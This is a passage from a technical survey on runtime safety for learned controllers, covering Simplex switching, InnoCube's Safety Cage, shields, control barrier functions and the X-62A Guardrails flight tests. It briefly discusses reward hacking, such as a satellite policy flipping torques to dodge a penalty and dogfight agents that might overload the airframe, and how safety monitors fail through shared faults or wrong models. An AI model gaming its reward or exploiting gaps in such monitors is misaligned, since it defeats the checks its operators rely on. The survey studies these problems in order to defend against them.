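This argument does not depend on the learned policy, so developers can retrain the policy without redoing the proof, whereas retraining invalidates the count of failure-free test missions. The proof must instead cover the backup, the set of recoverable states and the prediction. Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex as a complement to testing and verification when nobody can completely verify the learned part.

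### Switching while the backup can still recover

For a vehicle whose backup simply brakes as hard as it can, the recoverable states follow from the braking distance. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, this is

$$d_{\text{brake}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The delivery vehicle, travelling at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs one metre. Suppose the decision module checks the clearance ten times a second and switches when it falls below one metre. At 1.1 metres the vehicle passes the check. By the next check it has covered another 0.2 metres, so the backup starts braking with only 0.9 metres left and hits the obstacle at

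$$\sqrt{2^2-2\times 2\times 0.9}\approx 0.63\ \text{metres per second}.$$

The module has to switch at 1.2 metres to allow for the distance the vehicle covers between checks. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the vehicle would still hit the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second. The backup works perfectly in both collisions, but the module switches to it too late.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, apply this rule to a simulated rover that needs 0.20 metres to brake from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. They add a safety distance of 0.20 metres and another centimetre for obstacles that protrude between the sensors' lines of sight. The module therefore switches if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle at full speed, or 0.26 metres at half speed.

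Their second example, an artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes, shows that a state can become unrecoverable while every reading is still normal. The learned controller sets the insulin dose. The backup turns off the pump but cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. The module therefore predicts how far blood glucose would fall with the pump off, and switches to the backup before the predicted minimum drops below 4 millimoles per litre. If it waited until the measured level reached 4, the patient would already have received too much insulin.

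### Returning control to the learned controller

In the original design, the learned controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Newer versions switch back to it automatically. The condition for switching back must be stricter than the condition for switching to the backup, because if both switches happened at the same boundary, the two controllers could alternate many times a second. Phan and colleagues' rover returns to the learned controller only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which leaves room for five control periods at top speed.

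In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) balance a real pendulum with a neural network. Their decision module calculates an instability index that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until it falls below 0.1. To save computing time, they leave out the one-step prediction and rely on a cautious estimate of the recoverable set, but they acknowledge that the full guarantee requires the prediction.

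A fixed waiting time is simpler but can reduce performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, designed a controller for a parcel robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path along a pavement. They trained the learned controller with RL on recorded runs of conventional controllers, and stopped training a second version early to make it unsafe. The backup steers towards a point one metre ahead on the path, at no more than 0.5 metres per second. After every switch, it stays in charge for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest settling time in their analysis. They ran each controller 30 times in simulation on a track with square corners.

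| Controller | Greatest distance from the path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Learned, training stopped early | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Backup alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Simplex, fully trained | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Simplex, training stopped early | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

Simplex kept both learned controllers within the limit, including one that strayed almost three metres when run alone. But on this track, Simplex with the fully trained controller was barely faster than the backup alone, and its tracking was worse. The waiting time probably explains much of this, because the robot covers 6.2 metres in 12.45 seconds at half a metre per second, and the straights between corners are only 7.5 or 10 metres long. On a gently curving track, where the module hardly needed to switch, Simplex was about 9% faster than the backup alone.

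The 0.936-metre deviation also shows that the estimate of the recoverable set was wrong. Jäger and colleagues based that estimate on almost 1.2 million simulations of the backup, in which the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from any starting state they accepted. The square corners created situations that those simulations did not include, and the robot stayed within its limit because there was a margin to spare.

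Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) remove the fixed wait in a later version of the design, described in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system returns control as soon as the robot enters a region near the path where they have proved that the backup is stable. They also calculate separate recoverable sets for different path curvatures, so the robot doesn't have to be ready for a sharp bend on a straight pavement. The system has several backups with different settings, and a command is acceptable if any one of them could recover from its result. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. The system stayed safe under injected faults in tests that included a physical robot, although the learned controller was trained by imitation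 rather than RL.

### LeLaR, a learned controller in orbit

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that two German universities built and launched in January 2025. It turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor spins a wheel one way, the satellite rotates the other way. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 30 October 2025 InnoCube became the first spacecraft to orient itself in orbit with a learned controller.

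They trained the controller entirely in simulation, with an RL algorithm derived from PPO. Once a second, the controller receives the satellite's orientation error, rotation and wheel speeds, among other readings, and sets the torque of each wheel. To prepare it for differences between simulation and reality, they varied the satellite's simulated moments of inertia by up to 15% and added sensor noise they had measured in a cooled vacuum chamber.

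A failure analysis identified rotation faster than 20 degrees per second as the main danger. It could strain the flexible antennas, disrupt communication and reduce solar power. A faulty controller could cause it, but switching off wheels that had stored momentum could too, because that momentum passes to the satellite as the wheels slow down.

The team used a Safety Cage, a set of rules in the satellite's software with a monitor that runs separately from the controller. The Cage caps the wheels' torque and speed. If the satellite exceeds a limit such as 20 degrees per second, the Cage shuts the controller off and sends the wheels no further commands. An operator then has to reset the system. Each unsupervised experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

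The mission tightened its limits after launch, so the first controller flew under restrictions that it had never met in training.

| Quantity | Training of the first version | First manoeuvre | Later flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum wheel speed on the three axes, rpm | 16,400 each | 1,000, 1,000 and 500 | 1,500, 1,500 and 700 |
| Maximum change in wheel speed, rpm per second | 336 | 50 | 100 |
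| Maximum rotation of the satellite, degrees per second | No limit | 20 | 20 |

The wheel-speed caps do part of the shutdown rule's work. If the satellite and a wheel both start at rest, the satellite's rotation equals the wheel's speed multiplied by the ratio of their moments of inertia. About the long axis, where the satellite turns most easily, the later cap of 700 rpm allows

$$700\times\frac{5.68\times 10^{-5}}{9.85\times 10^{-3}}\approx 4.0\ \text{rpm}\approx 24\ \text{degrees per second}.$$

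The earlier cap of 500 rpm allows only 17 degrees per second, so from rest the first manoeuvre could not have broken the rotation limit, whatever the controller did. After the team relaxed the caps, safety on this axis also depended on the shutdown rule. The other two axes could reach only about 12 degrees per second.

In the first manoeuvre, the controller took 114 seconds to bring the satellite within one degree of its target on every axis. It worked within the caps, but it had never learned to limit its rotation and might have triggered the Cage on longer turns. Djebko and colleagues therefore trained it for another billion simulated steps with the new limits in place. They added a penalty on rotation above 10 degrees per second, which left a buffer below the Cage's limit, and a penalty on abrupt changes in torque. They included the second penalty to guard against reward hacking, because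 the policy could have learned to avoid the rotation penalty by switching rapidly between opposite torques.

In December the retrained controller completed one series of seven manoeuvres, settling in 44 to 96 seconds, and another of six, settling in 52 to 124 seconds. On average it took nearly twice as long as in simulation. The real wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, and could stick near zero speed. The simulator included neither problem. The controller still reached its target every time. The satellite's conventional controller came within one degree in only five of 13 comparable manoeuvres, but its engineers had designed it for a mission that needed accuracy no finer than 17 degrees and had not tuned it further. All these accuracies were measured with the same gyroscopes used to steer the satellite, so any error in the gyroscopes would not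 show up in them.

The Safety Cage never shut the controller off during the experiments. This is good evidence about the controller, but the shutdown remains untested in orbit. Because operators can change the limits by radio, they could lower the rotation limit for one harmless manoeuvre and check that the Cage shuts the controller off.

### Systems that cannot simply switch off

The Safety Cage leaves the satellite idle instead of handing over to another controller. Few machines can go idle this safely, but InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides, so it gains energy even while tumbling, and it has nothing nearby to hit.

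| System | Result of switching off | What the backup has to do |
|---|---|---|
| InnoCube | The satellite drifts and keeps its batteries charged | Nothing |
| Delivery vehicle | It rolls on until friction stops it | Brake, away from zones that spoil the cargo |
| Car in fast traffic | It slows down in its lane with traffic behind it | Slow down gradually and leave the traffic |
| Aircraft | It descends without control | Keep flying and eventually land |
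| Patient on vasopressors | Blood pressure may fall dangerously | Continue treatment until a doctor can decide |

When a car travelling at 30 metres per second makes an emergency stop, a driver following at the same speed with equally good brakes and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs a gap of at least 45 metres to avoid a collision. A backup controller that always makes an emergency stop can therefore cause a collision if the car behind is too close. Slowing gently and pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the backup then has to find the shoulder and detect other vehicles. Each added ability makes the backup harder to verify, and it may eventually need a neural network of its own.

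An aircraft's nearest safe state is a runway that may be an hour away. A simple backup could keep the wings level and the speed steady, but the aircraft would still have to land. The recoverable set must therefore include only states with enough fuel and height for the rest of the flight. For the sepsis patient, the best simple backup may be to hold the current dose for a few minutes. This becomes less safe as the patient's condition changes, so it needs a time limit and an available doctor. Leaving the artificial pancreas's pump off also becomes dangerous over time, because glucose rises too high.

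### Handing over to a person

Developers often name a person as the backup when no automatic one is good enough. The Simplex recoverable set then has to allow for the time that person needs to look up, understand the situation and act. If the driver of the car above needs eight seconds, the car travels 240 metres before braking starts and 315 metres before it stops. With an automatic backup that reacts in a tenth of a second, it stops in 78 metres. The driver therefore works as a backup only for dangers that the car detects more than 315 metres ahead.

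Besides having little time to react, the human backup for a controller that rarely fails gets little practice and has to take over in the situations that are hardest to control. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and its conventional autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had a few seconds to understand what had happened, put the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. All 228 people on board died. The Uber crash in Tempe also happened with a human backup at the wheel.

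People are more reliable when they have time. InnoCube's ground team could contact the satellite only during passes of about 12 minutes, so nobody expected an operator to stop a dangerous rotation. The Cage acts by itself, and the operator decides later whether to restart. Developers can do the same for a delivery vehicle by having the backup park it before anyone is called. A car or an aircraft needs an automatic backup that can keep it safe until the person is ready, which it usually lacks.

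### Switching too often

Unnecessary handovers can also prevent a system from completing its task. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested an existing design on a simulated car. The design uses a verified laser-scanner algorithm to find obstacles that the car's neural network has missed, and makes an emergency stop when it finds one. When the team placed an obstacle in the car's lane and made the network ignore it, the car crashed in all ten runs without this protection and in none with it. When they moved the obstacle to a neighbouring lane, where it was harmless, the protected car finished only one run in ten because it kept stopping for the obstacle.

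Their new design lets the verified part use the lane markings that the neural network detects. The verified part brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane and only releases the accelerator for those beside it. With this design, the car finished seven runs in ten, still without a collision. The proof assumes that obstacles either stay still or move away from the car.

A backup can also cause needless switching if it takes part in training. Phan and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum controller while the backup replaced every unrecoverable action, and used the replacement as the training example, so the policy was never trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. In later tests, it proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. Policies trained with a penalty for such actions proposed none. With the rover, Phan and colleagues continued training the policy whenever the backup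 was in control, and the share of runs that required a switch fell from 10% to 0.8%. Learning during operation in this way is easier to justify than most because the safety proof does not depend on the policy, but it means the controller no longer stays fixed after deployment.

Infrequent switches to the backup controller do not necessarily mean that the system is safe, because the module checks only for the hazards its designers specified. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Tsai and Hariri sent faulty commands to a simulated car, such as routes through restricted areas. With a Simplex system that checked for collisions and road departures, the car completed 44% of missions, no more than without it, and entered restricted areas just as often. A monitor that also predicted violations of the mission's rules raised completion to 73%.

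### Faults that disable both controllers

The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that safety also requires the backup and the decision module to run correctly. If they share a computer with a neural network that crashes or uses up the processor's time, all three may stop together.

Nesti and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing one computer into two isolated parts. The neural network runs under Linux in one part, and the backup, the decision module and the connections to the sensors and motor are in the other. The backup also takes over if the network's command arrives late. This is necessary because the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The two parts still share a circuit board, a power supply and the sensors.

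A second copy of the learned controller would make the same mistake as the first, so it would not help as a backup. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults shared by identical copies and the established defence is to use different designs. But controllers with different software can still depend on the same sensor. On InnoCube, a gyroscope that read too low would give the controller a false rotation rate and prevent the Cage from detecting the excess rotation. The cap on wheel speed would still help, because it uses a different measurement.

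Bansal and colleagues' design shows how an improvement in performance can introduce a shared fault. They justify using the lane markings by arguing that lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, in the sense that neither uses the other's output. But both come from the same neural network and the same sensors, so fog or a dirty lens could degrade them together. Suppose both have failed. Let $f_1$ be the chance that the lane error causes an accident by itself, $f_2$ the chance that an unchecked missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that the lane error misleads the verified part. The accident probability is $f_1$ in the older design and

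$$f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3$$

in the new one. With $f_1=0.1$, $f_2=0.9$ and $f_3=0.5$, it rises from 10% to about 50%, compared with 91% for a car with no protection. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal, which is true only if the two failures rarely coincide or a lane error seldom misleads the verified part. A team that adopts the design should measure how often both fail together, especially in bad weather, before counting the backup as independent protection.

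## Filters that correct unsafe commands

A safety filter changes a dangerous command from the learned controller and then lets the controller continue, whereas a Simplex system switches control of the whole machine to a backup. If the controller chooses from a short list of actions, engineers can compute beforehand which ones are safe in each state and block the rest with a filter called a shield. If the controller sets continuous quantities such as speed or roll rate, engineers usually use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of the set of safe states. Both methods need a model of the machine and its surroundings, and a safety rule that software can check.

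### Computing a shield

Suppose the delivery vehicle drives towards a wall along a narrow aisle that the engineers have divided into cells. Its speed is the number of cells it moves per step, up to a maximum of three. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and then it moves forward at that speed. It must never hit the wall.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute a shield from such a model and rule by working backwards from the collisions. A vehicle at speed 2 with no free cells ahead must hit the wall, because the lowest speed it can choose is 1. A vehicle at speed 3 with at most one free cell must hit it too. These states are lost. A vehicle at speed 3 with two free cells can avoid the wall for one step by braking to speed 2, but it is then at speed 2 with no free cells, so its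 original state is also lost. Another pass finds no more lost states, so the calculation ends.

The remaining states form the winning region $W$. In state $s$, the shield permits the actions

$$\text{safe}(s)=\{a : \text{every state that can follow } s \text{ and } a \text{ is in } W\}.$$

The table shows the speeds that the shield lets the vehicle choose next.

| Present speed | 0 free cells | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 or more |
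|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | Lost | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Lost | Lost | Lost | 2 | 2 | 2, 3 |

At speed 2 with three free cells ahead, the shield forbids speed 3, although the vehicle would end that step just short of the wall. A one-step check would allow speed 3, and the vehicle would crash on the next step.

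In the aisle, each action has only one result. When an action can have several, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst result the model allows. One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank with an inlet valve. Each second, up to one litre flows out, and between one and two litres flow in if the valve is open. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six litres could flow in before the valve can close again. Computing this shield took less than a second.

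They also prove that a shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation. A Simplex system can be stricter because its recoverable states depend on what one particular backup can do, while the winning region takes into account any sequence of actions.

The main obstacle is the number of states the shield has to analyse. The aisle needs only a few dozen, but a floor of 100 cells with four speeds, four directions and one forklift that could be in any cell has 160,000, and a second forklift raises the number to 16 million. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that avoids this by analysing only the next few steps while the system runs. But nobody can guarantee how long that analysis will take, so it suits agents that can safely wait for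 an answer, which a moving car usually can't.

A strict shield can also forbid too much when other agents are unpredictable. If the model includes every possible action by a forklift driver, the shield may never let the vehicle enter an aisle. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields, which block an action only if the chance of obeying the rule afterwards falls below a threshold. These are more practical, but the risks they allow can add up over a mission. A shield with a threshold of 99.9% allows an action that carries a 0.1% risk of collision and is otherwise harmless. A vehicle that takes such an action at each of 250 steps has a 22% chance of a collision.

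### Shielding during training and afterwards

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Either kind can protect an agent while it learns. The second kind can also protect a finished policy without retraining, because it needs only the policy's output. Developers could therefore put one around a policy they had bought from a supplier.

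Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields during training on several simulated tasks. In one, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In another, a car learned to drive round a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing when training ended. The result is encouraging, but the shields for the grid tasks used exact models of their environments, which developers of real machines do not have.

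When a shield replaces an action during training, developers can either penalise the action that the agent proposed or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. In the aisle, an agent trained the second way may learn to request speed 3 at every step, because the shield always turns the request into a safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, since even penalties do not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions.

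Adding a shield only after training avoids this habit, but the policy will never have experienced the shield's corrections, so they may bring it into states where it performs badly. The shield will keep the vehicle safe in those states to the extent that its model is accurate, but the vehicle may still fail to deliver anything.

### Neural networks with safety nets

In a few applications, engineers already know the right action for every input and use a neural network only to save memory. One example is the aircraft collision avoidance system that Bak and Tran examined. The full table that its networks copy needs hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory.

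*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compresses simplified versions of this table with a neural network and then checks the network against every entry. The entries the network gets wrong are stored in a second, much smaller table, called a safety net. In operation, the software looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if the input is not there. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the data. For horizontal manoeuvres, the network and its safety net together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

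Christensen and colleagues describe the outputs as 100% correct, which is true for the points in the table. Aircraft also fly between those points, where the network's answer may differ from the answers at neighbouring points. An earlier version of the method used formal verification to cover whole regions between the points, but only for aircraft at fixed speeds and at a single value of the time to closest approach. In both versions, "correct" means that the system agrees with the table, so the safety net will preserve any bad advice the table gives.

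The method is attractive for certification because a reviewer can check it exhaustively. But few RL systems can use it, because developers usually use RL when no table of correct answers exists.

### Control barrier functions

An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. In Tsai and colleagues' study, all 81 controllers kept the drone inside such a set. More often, only some commands keep the system inside, and the filter has to select them.

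A control barrier function $h$ gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command only if

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -\alpha h ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose $h$ is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. Two metres away, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second. Half a metre away, it may approach at only 0.5. At the wall, the permitted speed is zero, so the robot can never cross it.

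If a proposed command breaks this condition, the filter looks for the nearest one that satisfies it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the solution for a robot whose velocity the controller can set directly. If $v$ is the proposed velocity and $n$ is the direction in which $h$ increases by one metre per metre travelled, the corrected velocity is

$$v_{\text{safe}}=v+\max\bigl(0,\,-\alpha h-n\cdot v\bigr)\,n .$$

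Suppose the wall is 0.8 metres ahead and the policy commands 1.5 metres per second forwards and 0.5 sideways. The filter reduces the forward speed to 0.8 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot can continue along the wall, whereas a backup that brakes would stop it.

Real machines can't change velocity instantly, which makes it much harder to find a suitable $h$. The delivery vehicle brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared. With $\alpha=1$, a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second has to start slowing two metres from the wall, and its brakes are just strong enough to follow the rule. With $\alpha=4$, the same filter lets it continue at full speed until it is half a metre away and then requires four times the braking it has, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second.

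### The backup set and the blending rule in Guardrails

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for aircraft with a system called Guardrails. The method starts from a small set of states known to be safe under a backup controller, and uses simulation to find a larger one. For the delivery vehicle, the small set could be all the states in which it is stopped and clear of the wall, and the backup would be full braking.

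From the present state, the software simulates what would happen if the backup took over for the next $T$ seconds. Let $x_t$ be the state after $t$ seconds, $h$ the margin to the safety limits, and $h_b$ a function that is at least zero inside the small backup set. The value of the present state is

$$h_I=\min\Bigl\{h_b(x_T),\ \min_{0\le t\le T}h(x_t)\Bigr\}.$$

The value $h_I$ is at least zero if the backup would respect every limit on the way and reach the small set by the end. The states with $h_I\ge 0$ form an invariant set under the backup. A vehicle 1.5 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second would stop with half a metre to spare, so its smallest margin is 0.5 metres. If it were 0.9 metres away at the same speed, the margin would be −0.1 metres, so that state is outside the set. The simulation uses only commands that the machine can carry out, so the set already accounts for the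 limits of the brakes or control surfaces. The set depends on the choice of backup, and a weak one makes it needlessly small.

Guardrails then mixes the operator's command $u_{\text{op}}$ with the backup's command $u_b$:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{op}}+\lambda\,u_b,\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)} .$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 at the edge of the set, where the backup has full control, and falls towards zero further inside. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls. The table uses two values of $\beta$ for illustration.

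| Safety margin $h_I$ | Backup's weight, $\beta=1$ | Backup's weight, $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Suppose a pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second to the left and the backup commands the same rate to the right. With $\beta=1$, the aircraft rolls right at about 4 degrees per second when the margin is 0.5, and left at about 15 degrees per second when the margin is 2. With $\beta=2$, the pilot keeps more control until the aircraft is close to the limit, but the backup then takes over more abruptly.

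Most barrier-function filters solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the nearest safe command. Blending avoids both this and computing how $h_I$ changes with each part of the state, which is slow for a model as large as an aircraft's. However, blending generally changes the command more than safety requires.

### Flight tests on the X-62A VISTA

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on it between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in March 2026. They completed 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft on every flight, with instructions to push through the limits.

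The backup was a level turn through 180 degrees, away from the forbidden airspace. In a level turn at bank angle $\varphi$, the aircraft pulls $1/\cos\varphi$ times the force of gravity, and the radius of the turn is $V^2/(g\tan\varphi)$ at speed $V$. At a bank of 60 degrees, the aircraft pulls 2 g, and at 200 metres per second the radius would be about 2.4 kilometres, so the filter has to start the turn well before the aircraft reaches the boundary.

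| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within the limit, but the measured load exceeded it by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling and descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with some bouncing near the limits |
| A boundary on the ground (a geofence) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to it |
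| All three kinds together | Made repeated attempts, in one test for ten minutes | The aircraft kept to the altitude and position limits, with slight excesses in load |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate and write that Guardrails satisfied the limits in all tests. However, their measurements show small violations of the load limit, which they acknowledge later in the paper. The excess was minor for the pilot, but it matters for a method whose main advantage is a mathematical guarantee. Guardrails enforced this limit by capping the command, which assumes that the measured load follows the command smoothly and never overshoots it, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated. Because the software used only a cap, the load test provides little evidence about the backup set or the blending rule. The altitude and position tests provide better evidence about those.

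The model also simplified the aircraft to a point mass, set the angle between the wing and the airflow to zero, and left out wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and an aircraft that slows down too much can stall. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle of the airflow to prevent these losses. Guardrails had no rule about speed, so it could have kept the aircraft above its floor and clear of the boundary while the risk of a stall increased.

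The main limitation for RL is that the tests did not include a learned controller. The proof makes only mild assumptions about the operator's commands, so in principle a policy could replace the pilot. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits also provides a demanding test. But a policy might change its commands many times a second, faster than a human pilot can, and this could excite the fast responses that the simplified model leaves out.

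### Learned agents on the same aircraft

RL-trained agents had already flown the X-62A in Air Combat Evolution, an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes how the agents learned by reward in "billions" of simulated runs. They consistently beat human pilots in the simulations, which at first had no rule against overloading the airframe. The developers added that limit before the agents flew the real aircraft. An agent that had learned to win by turning harder than the wings could bear would have been reward hacking.

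The first flights took place in December 2022, with agents from four organisations and a safety pilot on board. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the team met no major problems but found some differences between the flights and the simulations. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16 (DefenseScoop, 2024).

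In these mock dogfights, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The safety pilots could disengage the agent at any time but never did during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was their closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would have had to act well before the aircraft were that close, so the test's safety also depended on how the team planned the encounters. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to head-on ones.

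The absence of takeovers in 21 flights is encouraging, but it is weak statistical evidence of safety. Even if every flight had used the same software, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of such flights would need a takeover. But Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the programme, so the flights tested more than one version.

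Learned agents have continued to fly with people supervising them. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes 27 intercepts by AI agents over eight flights, and DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet. The obvious next experiment is to let a learned agent fly under Guardrails, with a safety pilot on board and the same instructions to attack the limits.

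### What the guarantee assumes

The proof behind a filter shows that the system stays safe if the model, the state estimate and the rule are all right. Any one of the three can be wrong on its own.

If the model is wrong, the filter may accept a command that it should block. In the aisle, a vehicle at speed 3 with three free cells is safe because it can brake at every step. If the wheels slip and it fails to slow down on the first step, it moves three cells, reaches the wall at speed 3 and crashes on the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues' calculation treats the game as won once the environment does something that the model rules out, so the shield no longer guarantees safety after that point. A team should therefore connect the shield to a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when this happens. The team can also make the model more pessimistic, for instance by assuming that the brakes may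 fail for one step, but this lowers speeds everywhere.

An error in the state estimate moves the filter's boundary without anyone noticing. If an altimeter reads 300 feet too high, a filter meant to keep an aircraft above 18,700 feet will let it descend to 18,400. The filter cannot correct this error if it relies on the same altimeter as the learned controller.

Many systems also observe only part of the state, so a safe filter must allow for every state that fits the observations. Suppose the vehicle's sensor can be wrong by one cell. If the vehicle is moving at speed 2 and the sensor reads three free cells, there may be only two, so the shield must slow the vehicle to speed 1, although speed 2 would be safe if the reading were exact. A forklift hidden behind a shelf is harder to deal with because it could come out at any moment. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields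 to handle delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator. Delay is one of the easier cases because the model limits how far things can have moved since the last observation.

The rule may leave out a hazard, as it did with the aircraft's speed. If developers infer the rule from demonstrations, the filter will also enforce any mistakes in it.

### Over-caution and getting stuck

Allowing for all these errors makes a filter conservative, and some methods make it more so. Könighofer and colleagues describe one that uses only linear barrier functions, which are easy to compute but must exclude many safe states to be sure of excluding the dangerous ones. On the X-62A, Guardrails began to intervene rather far from the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues could reduce this distance by changing the blending weight or the backup manoeuvre. But they also wanted to reduce the bouncing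 near the limits, which is done by giving the pilot less control there.

A filter can also stop a machine from ever finishing its task. For example, a policy may command a robot to drive straight at a goal directly behind a round pillar. As the robot nears the pillar, the filter gradually removes its forward speed. The command has no sideways component, so the robot stops safely in front of the pillar and never reaches the goal. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists such unwanted resting points among the side effects of these filters, along with endless cycles and unbounded paths. It proposes optimising the controller and the filter together. In simulated obstacle-avoidance problems, this could remove the resting points that had trapped the system. The method works for linear systems with linear controllers,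 but most learned controllers are neural networks.

RL offers another solution, because an agent that trains with the filter on can learn that driving straight at the pillar earns nothing. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not lower the performance an agent can eventually reach, compared with the best policy that obeys the same constraint. This answers a common objection to filters, but the result doesn't cover how long training will take, and a filter that forbids more than the constraint requires can still reduce performance.

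### Agents that come to depend on the filter

Training with a filter may produce an agent that is safe only because of the filter. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance...*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to investigate this and found that it sometimes happens. The table shows results for agents trained with PPO and a filter that switched to a backup controller when necessary. Some of these agents received a penalty whenever the filter intervened.

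| Simulated task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing a pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking a spacecraft in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking a spacecraft in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking a spacecraft in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

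Hamilton and colleagues conclude that penalties make agents less likely to depend on the filter. The results from the three-dimensional task fit this conclusion well. In the two-dimensional task, the penalty narrowed the gap between performance with and without the filter, but partly by making the agents perform worse with it on. Results also varied widely between the ten training runs for each setting, so whether a particular agent becomes dependent is partly due to chance. All the agents observed the full state, which real agents rarely do.

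Yang and colleagues found a larger effect with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They tested each kind of agent in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

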